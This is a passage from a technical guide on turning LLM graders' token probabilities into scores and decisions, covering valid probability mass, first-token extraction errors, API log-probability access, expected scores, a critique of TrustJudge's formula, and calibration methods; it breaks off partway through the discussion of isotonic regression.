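For yes-or-no verdicts read at the right position, probabilities calculated from the top 20 tokens perform almost the same as those calculated from the full vocabulary. In *Auditing the Judge*, the largest difference in AUROC was 0.00009, and both verdicts were missing from the top 20 tokens in at most 7 of 4,883 cases.

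### What rescaling hides

Suppose a grader gives "pass" a probability of 0.06 and "fail" 0.04. Rescaling turns these into 60% and 40%, exactly what it would return for 0.6 and 0.4. In the earlier formula for a yes-or-no grader, multiplying both $Y$ and $N$ by the same factor $c$ has no effect on the result:

$$\frac{cY}{cY + cN} = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

The valid mass is 0.10 in one case and 1.00 in the other, but rescaling hides this difference. When it is 0.10, the rescaled 60% probability of a pass describes only the one reply in ten that would start with a bare verdict. The other nine might start with "This answer" and reach a verdict later. If 80% of those end in "fail" and the rest in "pass", the overall probability of a pass is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.24, not 0.60.

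The remedy is to store the valid mass next to the rescaled probabilities and to read the full replies wherever it is low. A low value can mean the pipeline is reading the wrong position, the list of spellings is incomplete, or the grader is refusing to answer. Constrained decoding does the same rescaling inside the decoder, so a pipeline that uses it may not have access to the valid mass.

The share of probability on valid answers depends on the model and the task. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that most models trained to follow instructions put more of their probability on the relevant words than the base models they came from.

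A high valid mass doesn't make the probabilities accurate. *From Generation to Scoring* points out that rescaling over two tokens does not calibrate the scores. *ReGround* calls its rescaled probability "calibrated", but its formula only divides one probability by the sum of two. Verdicts with a rescaled probability of 0.9 may still be right only 70% of the time.

### Does the first token match the written answer?

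Researchers have tested this mainly on multiple-choice questions, where a common shortcut is to compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token of the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told the model to give only a single letter, then compared the most probable letter with the answer it wrote. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added Gemma, whose results are in the last row of this table. The questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

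| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Part of the disagreement comes from formatting. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the results slightly more robust to changes in the question, but the written answers were still more robust.

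Refusals also cause the first token to disagree with the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, yet the first-token method still recorded a letter for each one. On survey questions about public issues, the same model refused up to about half the time, and its first token disagreed with its text in up to 66.2% of cases. A grader could similarly refuse to rate offensive text, and the pipeline would still record a verdict.

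These models are now old, but *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in newer ones. It measured how often the most probable first token was a valid option. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it was valid for only 9.5% of questions. Comparing just the valid letters still gave 63.1% accuracy, so their probabilities can be informative even when their total is small. When the researchers started the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the share of valid first tokens rose to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%. This prefilling worked less well for Phi-4, whose share of valid first tokens on MMLU rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

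The first token can match an allowed verdict without being the grader's verdict. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is just an article. This error doesn't lower the valid mass, because "A" is on the list of allowed verdicts, but you can find it by comparing a sample of the extracted verdicts with the full replies.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

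A developer who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the log-probability of every token. For commercial models, access to log-probabilities depends on the model, the interface and the settings.

**OpenAI's models.** In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an example request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano, which is not a reasoning model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, don't support log-probabilities, according to Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure service. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that requests to the GPT-5 series return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

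Turning reasoning off may make log-probabilities available. In January 2026, a user reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned them with the reasoning effort set to "none". When the user also required the reply to follow a fixed JSON format, the list of log-probabilities came back empty. Developers may therefore have to choose between a guaranteed format and access to the probabilities.

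**Google's models.** *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* obtained the top 20 log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Apart from Microsoft's page, this evidence comes from researchers and forum users, not from the providers' reference pages. It doesn't establish what the newest models support, and it goes out of date quickly. In 2025, Thelwall and Yang wrote that ChatGPT returned at most five alternatives per token and Gemini returned none. The safest check is to send a test request with the exact model, interface and output format that the pipeline will use.

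### Estimating the probabilities from repeated samples

If an interface returns only text, a pipeline can run the grader $n$ times on the same item and count the verdicts. If $k$ of the $n$ replies say "pass", the estimated probability of a pass is $k/n$. Each reply is a pass with probability $p$, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent replies divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error is

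$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| True probability | Standard error, 10 samples | Standard error, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024) used about 100 samples per item to estimate the probabilities of scores for summaries of product reviews. Even 100 samples can't reliably detect small differences. In the earlier example, answers A and B have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 for a score of 4. With 100 samples of each, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.07, and the true difference is only 0.10.

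Rare verdicts are easy to miss. In the worked example, a score of 2 had a probability of 0.0032, so 100 samples at temperature 1 would contain no 2 about 73% of the time. If all the samples agree, putting the observed frequency into the formula gives a misleading standard error of zero. *Auditing the Judge* avoids this problem by using Wilson intervals for proportions based on small counts. For ten passes out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1.

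Sampling handles preambles, spelling variants and multi-digit scores much more easily than reading log-probabilities does, because the pipeline reads finished replies. It can also count refusals as a separate outcome. If the grader reasons before its verdict, the samples cover different reasoning traces. However, the samples reflect the temperature the provider actually used, and Microsoft also lists the temperature setting as unsupported for reasoning models.

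Asking the grader to state the probabilities takes only one call, but it worked badly when Thelwall and Yang asked GPT-4o mini for the percentage chance of each score. For articles in medicine and the life sciences, more than half of the replies contained the same four numbers: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. When the model scored the articles that had received these percentages, it gave more than 90% of them three stars. The probabilities read from the score token matched the scores in repeated runs much more closely.

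## Expected scores

An expected score is the mean of the verdict distribution. If a scale runs from 1 to $K$ and $p(s)$ is the probability of score $s$, the expected score is

$$\mu = \sum_{s=1}^{K} s\,p(s)$$

The expected score for answer B in the running example is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.40. Answer A gets 3.95 and answer C gets 3.40. Greedy decoding would give A and B a 4 and C a 5. The expected score minimises squared error (see the section on greedy decoding), and it needs no extra calls if the interface returns log-probabilities.

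Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced this weighting for language-model graders in *G-Eval*. Their graders gave most texts the same digit and returned whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, so many texts of different quality got the same score. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 replies per text and used each score's frequency as its probability, which amounts to averaging the 20 scores.

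Twenty samples give a fairly rough average. Answer B's scores have a standard deviation of 0.92, so the standard error of their average is 0.92/√20, or about 0.21. The estimated difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.26, compared with a true difference of 0.55. Reading the probabilities from a single call avoids this sampling error.

### How often the mean beats the mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi made the broadest comparison of the mean and the mode. They ran four graders, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with pointwise, pairwise and listwise grading. The mean outperformed the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

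The mean won 92 of 120 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. But the comparisons share graders and test items, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent ones would. The mean is a good default, but it failed to win 28 of the comparisons, so a developer with labelled data should still check it on their own grader and task.

### Why it wins: ties

Most of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from pairs of answers that the mode scores equally. On a nine-point scale, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mean picked the better answer in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's.

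A tie counts as half right, since guessing would be correct half the time. Breaking the ties therefore adds this much accuracy:

| Grader | Pairs tied by the mode | Mean correct on those pairs | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 72% | 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) = 3.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 69% | 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50) = 6.7 points |

These gains make up most of the accuracy gap between the two methods. The rest comes from pairs whose means are in the opposite order to their modes, such as answers A and C.

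Llama's tie rate of 35% is high for a nine-point scale. A grader that spread its scores evenly and independently over nine values would tie on 11% of pairs, and one that used only three values this way would tie on about a third. Llama probably used more than three scores, because two answers to the same question are often of similar quality, which also produces ties. Even so, the number of points on a scale is a poor guide to how many of them a grader uses.

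The way an evaluation treats ties can also hide the gain. In *G-Eval*, weighting by probability lowered one measure of the GPT-4 grader's agreement with human ratings of summaries, Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Liu, Iter and colleagues attributed the drop to ties in the unweighted scores. A tied pair counts as neither, so a grader that gives both summaries in a difficult pair the same score avoids ranking them in the wrong order.

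The mean's ability to break ties matters less on a leaderboard, which averages hundreds of scores per model. Verdicts sampled at temperature 1 also average out to the mean. If a typical verdict distribution has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, sampling adds a standard error of only 0.4/√500, or 0.02 points, over 500 items. Greedy scores don't converge to the same value. For answers A, B and C, the modes average 4.33 and the means 3.58, and adding more answers like these would not shrink the difference.

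Ties do more damage in training. Wang, Song and colleagues, who developed TrustJudge, used graders to choose better and worse answers for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on such pairs. They compared ordinary five-point scores with expected scores on a 100-point scale, then measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

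| Model | Before preference training | Five-point scores | 100-point expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.95% | 20.93% | 24.16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.07% | 15.09% | 18.76% |

For Llama, the gain over five-point scores is 3.23 points. The text of the paper gives it as 16.21, but that is the improvement over the model before preference training. With a correction for answer length, the gain over five-point scores shrinks to 1.39 points for Llama and 1.72 for Qwen. The experiment changed the scale and the scoring rule together, so the gain can't be credited to the expected score alone.

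### Finer scales

A developer can also reduce ties by giving the grader more scores to choose from. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a 99-point scale as well as the nine-point one, and Wang, Song and colleagues tested scales of 5, 10 and 100 points.

TrustJudge measures the conflict ratio, the share of answer pairs where a grader's separate scores disagree with its direct comparison. In an ablation, a test of a method's components, Wang, Song and colleagues measured the effects of averaging the scores and of using a 100-point scale. The first three columns come from that ablation and the last from the main experiment.

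| Grader | Ordinary five-point scores | Averaging added | 100-point scale added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 26.10% | 24.54% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 17.08% | 17.94% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 25.50% | 24.01% | 22.60% |

The ablation appears to add each component separately, since the full method does better than either one alone. For Llama-3.1-70B, averaging lowers the conflict ratio by 6.2 points and the finer scale lowers it by 5.4. Together they lower it by 8.4 points, less than the sum of 11.6, because both changes break ties. A pipeline that can't read log-probabilities can therefore get a good part of the benefit by asking for a score out of 100.

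The finer scale also has drawbacks. Nobody can write 100 distinct rubric descriptions, so no definition separates a 73 from a 74. The expected score is also harder to calculate, because TrustJudge read only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, too few to cover 100 scores.

### Other ways to summarise the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean with several other summaries of the same distribution.

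The median is less sensitive than the mean to a small probability on an extreme score, but it is normally one of the scores on the scale, so it is prone to the same ties as the mode. The medians of A, B and C are 4, 4 and 5, the same as their modes.

A risk-averse mean lowers an answer's score when the grader is uncertain about it. One version subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which gives 3.21 for A, 2.48 for B and 1.44 for C. B and C have the same plain mean, but C ranks last here because it has a 40% chance of a 1.

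Subtracting the full standard deviation has an odd side effect, because it also penalises an answer for the chance that it deserves more than its average. A version that counts only the scores below the mean replaces the standard deviation with

$$\sigma_- = \sqrt{\sum_{s<\mu} (\mu - s)^2\,p(s)}$$

The scores then become 3.38, 2.67 and 1.88, in the same order.

Wang, Zhang and Choi report that risk aversion often improved performance. This may be because a grader rarely assigns probability to a bad score unless something in the answer looks wrong, so the lower tail may indicate a flaw that barely changes the average. Whether risk aversion suits a pipeline also depends on the consequences of errors. A filter for medical advice should probably reject answer C. Someone looking for the best of fifty story drafts might prefer C to B, because they can discard it if it turns out to be a 1.

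**Probability of superiority** compares two answers directly. It is the chance that a score drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{PS}(X, Y) = P(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y)$$

A always beats C if C scores 1, which has a probability of 0.40. If C scores 5, A can at best tie, and both score 5 with probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. If a tie counts as half a win, the probability that A is superior is 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46. C therefore wins this comparison even though its mean is more than half a point lower. C also beats B with probability 0.60, and A beats B with probability 0.67.

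The mean and the probability of superiority rank A and C differently because only the mean depends on how much an answer wins or loses by. C usually beats A by one point and sometimes loses to it by three. When only the winner matters, as in a benchmark of answer pairs, ignoring the margin is reasonable.

The probability of superiority can produce cycles. Suppose one answer always scores 3. A second scores 4 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45, and a third scores 5 with probability 0.45 and 2 with probability 0.55. The second beats the first 55% of the time, the first beats the third 55% of the time, and the third beats the second about 70% of the time, so none of the three is best. Ranking by mean can't produce a cycle because each answer gets a single number, here 3.00, 2.65 and 3.35.

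### Averaging both orders before deciding

When a grader compares each pair of answers in both orders, it gives two verdicts, and the usual rule is to call a tie if they conflict. This rule discards how strongly the grader preferred each answer.

Suppose a grader compares answers X and Y, with these invented probabilities:

| Order | X wins | Tie | Y wins | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | X |
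| Y shown first | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Y |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.625 | Y |

The grader favours whichever answer comes first, so its two verdicts conflict and the usual rule records a tie. But it gives Y a much higher probability when Y comes first than it gives X when X comes first. Averaging the probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner therefore gives the verdict to Y.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging one grader's probabilities over the two orders before taking the mode raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. This gain is far larger than the one that comes from ties when pointwise scoring switches from the mode to the mean, and it needs no extra calls if the pipeline already runs both orders. The gain should be smaller for a grader with little position bias, since its two verdicts rarely conflict.

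When a pairwise verdict has only two options, the mean and mode always agree within a single presentation order, because an option with more than half the probability is both the most likely verdict and the one the average favours. The combined verdict across both orders can still depend on whether the pipeline averages before or after it decides.

Averaging a grader's probabilities over both answer orders removes position bias only if the bias is about equally strong in each order. If the grader gives whichever answer comes first a probability of 0.99, both answers average 0.50 and small fluctuations decide the verdict. Recording a tie would be more accurate in that case.

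### TrustJudge and consistent verdicts

Wang, Song and colleagues built TrustJudge to reduce contradictions in a grader's verdicts. It uses the expected score for single answers and combines the results from both answer orders for pairs. They tested it on strong and weak models' answers to 80 MT-Bench and 500 Arena-Hard questions, with reference verdicts that people had checked.

**Scores against comparisons.** With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, the conflict ratio fell from 23.32% with ordinary scores to 14.89% with TrustJudge. Most of this gain was available from the method in *G-Eval*. Wang, Song and colleagues ran a version of it that multiplies each score by its raw probability without rescaling:

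| Grader | Ordinary scores | G-Eval-style scores | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

For the 70B model, G-Eval-style scoring achieved 7.55 of the 8.43 points. The remaining difference between the two methods is also unreliable. In a second experiment, three small graders scored answers in eight categories, such as coding and writing, on a five-point scale. Across all 24 combinations of grader and category, the mean conflict ratio was 23.3% for ordinary scores, 20.6% for TrustJudge and 20.1% for the G-Eval style. But when Qwen2.5-7B graded writing, both methods raised the conflict ratio from 21% to about 30%.

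In principle, rescaling should still matter, because without it the score depends on the valid mass. If the valid mass for answer A were 0.90, its unscaled score would be 0.90 × 3.95 = 3.56, so A would lose 0.39 points because the grader might have started its reply with something other than a valid score. Answers with different valid masses would also lose different proportions of their scores. Rescaling removes this problem.

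The comparison with ordinary scores probably overstates the benefit of both averaging methods. Wang, Song and colleagues define the ordinary score as the mode in their proofs, but they ran the graders at temperature 1, so the ordinary scores in the experiment were presumably random draws. In an example from the paper, a grader assigns a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4. The mode is 3 and the mean is 3.38, but a random draw gives a 4 more than a third of the time. Some of the conflicts that averaging removed were therefore probably sampling noise, which greedy decoding would also have removed.

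Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other in two ways. The grader may rate X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, or it may rate X and Y as tied and Y and Z as tied but X above Z. Wang, Song and colleagues counted the groups of five answers that contained at least one such contradiction, and measured how often the verdict on a pair matched the reference.

| Grader | Contradictions, usual rule | Contradictions, TrustJudge | Match, usual rule | Match, TrustJudge |
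|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69% | 17.76% | 72.06% | 78.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03% | 8.46% | 75.67% | 81.68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22% | 4.40% | 80.42% | 81.61% |
| GPT-4o | 24.33% | 6.01% | 78.67% | 81.51% |

Ties account for 85% of the contradictions for the 8B Llama and 90% for the 70B one. The usual rule declares a tie whenever the two orders give conflicting verdicts, while TrustJudge adds up the probabilities from both orders and reports a tie only if that is the most probable outcome. Fewer ties leave fewer opportunities for this kind of contradiction, even if the grader is no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

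It's also debatable whether the pattern with two ties is a mistake. If Y is slightly worse than X, and Z is slightly worse than Y, a grader that treats small differences as ties should call X and Y a tie, call Y and Z a tie, and still prefer X to Z. People do the same when they compare weights or colours that differ very little.

A grader that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, provided no two answers have the same length, so consistency alone is weak evidence of good grading. Agreement with the reference verdicts is better evidence, and it improved for all four graders. But this measure counts a tie as completely wrong when one answer is better according to the reference, so it also favours methods that produce fewer ties. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement rose by only 1.19 points, so any improvement in its choice of answers was much smaller than the drop in contradictions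 from 15.22% to 4.40%.

When a pair's verdicts conflict, TrustJudge can also keep the verdict from the order in which the text has lower perplexity, meaning it is more predictable to the grader. This worked slightly less well for three of the four graders in the ablation and better for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its practical advantage is that the software doesn't need to locate the verdict token.

### A problem in TrustJudge's printed formula

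TrustJudge's text and its formula describe different calculations. The text converts the grader's probabilities to logits and applies the softmax function to them. The printed formula instead applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves:

$$S = \sum_s s\,\frac{\exp(p(s))}{\sum_{t}\exp(p(t))}$$

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a weight equal to its exponential ranges from 1 for an impossible score to 2.72 for a certain one. For answer A, the weights for scores 1 to 5 are 1.00, 1.05, 1.16, 1.82 and 1.22, which give an expected score of 3.19 instead of 3.95. B gets 3.09 and C gets 3.10.

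This formula pulls every score towards the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gives 3.51 when the grader assigns all its probability to 5, and 2.49 when the grader assigns it all to 1. On a scale from 1 to 100, all results would fall between 49.7 and 51.3.

The squeezing barely affects the order of the answers, however. For small probabilities, $\exp(p)$ is close to $1 + p$, which turns the formula into approximately

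$$S \approx \frac{\sum_s s + \mu}{K + 1}$$

This score rises with the ordinary mean $\mu$, so it ranks most answers in the same order. The conflict ratio depends only on the order, so TrustJudge's results on it could hold under either calculation. But this score would be useless as an estimate of a human rating.

A second formula, which converts a 100-point score back to the five-point scale, has a similar slip. It multiplies the score by 4/99 but doesn't shift it to start at 1, so 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5. The theoretical appendix uses the plain mean throughout, so it is unclear which calculation produced the results. Anyone adopting the method should use the plain mean of the rescaled probabilities.

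### Does the expected score preserve uncertainty?

A single average can't preserve the full entropy of a grader's assessment on a scale with more than two points, though Wang, Song and colleagues describe their expected score as doing so.

The expected score preserves a slight preference between scores. If a grader gives an answer a probability of 0.55 for a 4 and 0.45 for a 3, the mean is 3.55. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, the mean is 3.95. Greedy decoding returns 4 in both cases. When all the probability lies on two known scores, the mean determines both probabilities, and TrustJudge's proof uses this case. A yes-or-no grader always meets this condition. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the expected score is the probability of yes, so it loses no information.

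With three or more scores, the same mean can come from many distributions. A mean of 3.40 on a five-point scale could come from a grader that is torn between 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of 0.49. It could also come from answer C, with a standard deviation of 1.96. In general, for a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation for a given mean is

$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{(\mu - 1)(5 - \mu)}$$

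An expected score very close to either end of the scale implies that the grader was fairly sure. On a 1-to-5 scale, for example, a mean of 4.9 limits the standard deviation to 0.62. A score near the middle implies almost nothing about the grader's certainty. Many of the uncertain cases, which a developer would most want to send to a person, score there, as do answers the grader confidently considers average.

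Taking the mean also treats the steps between scores as equal. A rubric may define a 1 as dangerous, a 2 as unhelpful and a 5 as excellent without establishing that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Answers B and C tie at 3.40 only because of this equal spacing. If a dangerous answer were worth 0 instead of 1, B would average 3.35 and C 3.00. If an excellent answer were worth 7 instead of 5, C would average 4.60 and rank above A, at 4.35. Such changes don't affect the most likely rubric level or the probability of superiority, because neither depends on the distances between scores.

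Averaging is still an option, since any decision that weighs a bad outcome against a good one needs to assign values to both, but developers have reason to choose those values deliberately. They can replace the score $s$ in the formula with a value $u(s)$ for each level of the rubric. If the pipeline stored the whole distribution, they can change these values later without running the grader again.

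### When one score has nearly all the probability

The expected score adds little when the grader gives one score almost all the probability. In the reply that Thelwall and Yang printed in full, a score of 3 had a probability of 0.99678, and the expected score was 2.997. Graders that write out their reasoning before scoring often produce distributions this concentrated.

The mean can still break ties between such answers, but it relies on tiny differences. If a second article had the probabilities for 2 and 4 swapped, its mean would be 3.003, only 0.006 higher. Thelwall and Yang saw the gap between two logits shift by about 1 between identical calls. A shift of that size in the first article would raise the probability of a 2 from 0.003 to about 0.009 and lower the mean by 0.005, nearly the whole difference between the two articles.

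In *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, Zawistowski (2024) proposed calculating the mean at a high temperature, so that less likely scores count for more. At a temperature of 5, the two articles above would have mean scores of 2.88 and 3.12, and the difference between them would grow from 0.006 to 0.24.

Zawistowski tested this on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, correlations with the human ratings rose from 6–8% with greedy decoding to 13–28%. For the larger Mixtral, they rose from 20–46% to 37–56%. Both comparisons change two things at once, replacing the mode with the mean and raising the temperature from normal to high. The models are also old, and Mistral remained a poor grader despite the improvement.

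Magnifying the differences can't by itself improve a ranking, because it also magnifies the noise. A high temperature can only help by changing the order of the answers. The mathematics shows what that order depends on. If $\bar{s}$ is the middle of the scale, then for a high temperature $T$ the mean is approximately

$$\mu_T \approx \bar{s} + \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{s}(s - \bar{s})\,\ln p(s)$$

The ordinary mean weights each score by its probability. At a high temperature, the mean instead depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, and the scores furthest from the middle have the most influence. In effect, it measures whether the log-probabilities rise or fall from the bottom of the scale to the top. Lowering the probability of a 1 from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the ordinary mean, but it can change the order of two answers at a high temperature.

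That makes the method sensitive to values that a commercial interface may not return. If a score is missing from the list of top tokens, a pipeline might fill in a probability of 0.00001 when the true value is 0.000000001. At temperature 1, neither value noticeably affects the mean. At temperature 5, the missing score gets a weight of 0.10 with the filled-in value and 0.016 with the true one, before rescaling. The remedy therefore works best with an open model, where every log-probability is available. Choosing the right temperature also requires labelled examples, because it can't be determined from the distribution alone.

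A high-temperature mean is useful only for ranking. An article that the grader gave a near-certain 3 had a mean of 2.88 at a temperature of 5, and a near-certain 5 would also move towards the middle. Converting these means back to the original scale requires labelled data.

### When an expected score is enough to combine graders

A pipeline that uses several graders, as *JudgeMoE* did, has to merge their verdicts. The merging rule determines whether the pipeline needs each grader's full distribution over scores or only the expected score.

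Suppose the combined distribution is a weighted average, in which grader $k$ has a fixed weight $w_k$, the weights sum to 1, and the pipeline reports only the mean. Then

$$\sum_s s \sum_k w_k\,p_k(s) = \sum_k w_k \sum_s s\,p_k(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\mu_k$$

The mean of the combined distribution is the weighted average of the graders' means. Under this rule, a developer needs to store only one expected score per grader, and can fit new weights later from those scores and a set of human ratings.

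Other rules for combining graders' scores need the full distributions. A pipeline that gives more weight to whichever grader is more certain about an item needs each grader's spread. A pipeline that multiplies the graders' probabilities, as it might when they base their verdicts on independent evidence, also needs the shape of each distribution. Suppose one grader assigns distribution A to an answer and another assigns it distribution C. Averaging gives a score of 3.68, while multiplying gives 5, because 5 is the only score to which both graders assign any probability.

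The expected scores also don't show the kind of disagreement behind the combined result. Six graders with a mean of 3.40 each may all rate the answer as mediocre, or each may split its probability between 1 and 5.

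## Turning a probability into a decision with a calibrated threshold

A filter has to accept or reject each answer, so someone has to decide how probable "good" must be for an answer to pass. The right cut-off depends on how harmful it is to accept a bad answer compared with rejecting a good one.

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is good. Accepting a bad answer (a false acceptance) costs $c_{FA}$, rejecting a good one (a false rejection) costs $c_{FR}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$, and rejecting has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FR}$. Accepting costs no more than rejecting when

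$$(1-p)\,c_{FA} \le p\,c_{FR} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_{FR}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a false acceptance to the loss from a false rejection. If these losses are 9 and 1, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with a 0.8 probability of being correct should then fail, because accepting it has an expected loss of 1.8 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.8.

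When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the rule picks the more probable label. Greedy decoding between two single-token labels also picks the more probable one, so it is equivalent to using this threshold.

Suppose an answer in the running example counts as good if it deserves a 4 or a 5. The last column shows what happens if a 3 also counts as good.

| Answer | Probability of 4 or 5 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Probability of 3, 4 or 5 |
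|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | pass | pass | 0.95 |
| B | 0.55 | pass | fail | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | pass | fail | 0.60 |

The definition of "good" can matter as much as the cut-off. C ranks above B under the strict definition but well below it under the lenient one, because B's bad scores are mostly 3s and C's are all 1s.

### Raw probabilities are often too high

The formula works only if answers given a probability of 0.9 are good about 90% of the time. Raw token probabilities often don't meet this condition. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a rule that accepted a pairwise verdict whenever the grader gave it a probability of at least 0.9. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were accepted in 90.7% of comparisons, and 25.1% of those accepted disagreed with the human preference. For Llama-3.1-70B, 18.4% of accepted verdicts disagreed. If the probabilities had been calibrated,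 no more than 10% would have disagreed, apart from sampling error.

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group verdicts with similar probabilities, measure the gap between the average probability and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found ECEs between 0.196 and 0.374 for the raw probabilities of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B on two sets of human preferences. On one set, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.217. If it was overconfident in every group, its average probability was about 94%.

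### Three ways to calibrate

Calibration replaces a grader's raw probability with an estimate of how often answers given that probability are good. Suppose a grader gave about 0.95 to each of 200 answers, and people judged 160 of them good. The calibrated probability should then be about 0.80. If accepting a bad answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold for acceptance is 0.9, so calibration changes the verdict on these answers from accept to reject.

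Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of the probability, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a yes-or-no grader with one token per label, the log-odds are the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$ and converts the result back to a probability:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

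The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.80 are 1.39, so $T$ must be 2.12 in the example. The same $T$ turns 0.05 into 0.20 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. It turns 0.99 into 0.897, so even a raw probability of 0.99 falls just below the threshold of 0.9.

This is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, except that developers choose the $T$ that minimises the log loss on labelled examples. The log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives 0.5 to 3 as the typical range for $T$. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains a small model to check answers against a reference, reports near-perfect calibration with a $T$ of 1.75.

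Temperature scaling treats both labels alike, so it can't correct a grader that is simply too lenient. Platt scaling adds an offset for this purpose:

$$q = \sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

Suppose that 80% of the answers with a raw probability of 0.95 are good, as before, but only 10% of those with a raw probability of 0.05. Fitting both points gives $a = 0.61$ and $b = -0.41$. A raw 0.5 now becomes 0.40, and an answer needs a raw 0.66 to have an even chance of being good. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can therefore change verdicts even when the threshold is 0.5.

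Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve, only that a higher raw probability never means a lower calibrated one. Where the labels break this order, the algorithm merges neighbouring groups and gives them their average. Here is an invented example with 100 labelled answers at each of four raw probabilities:

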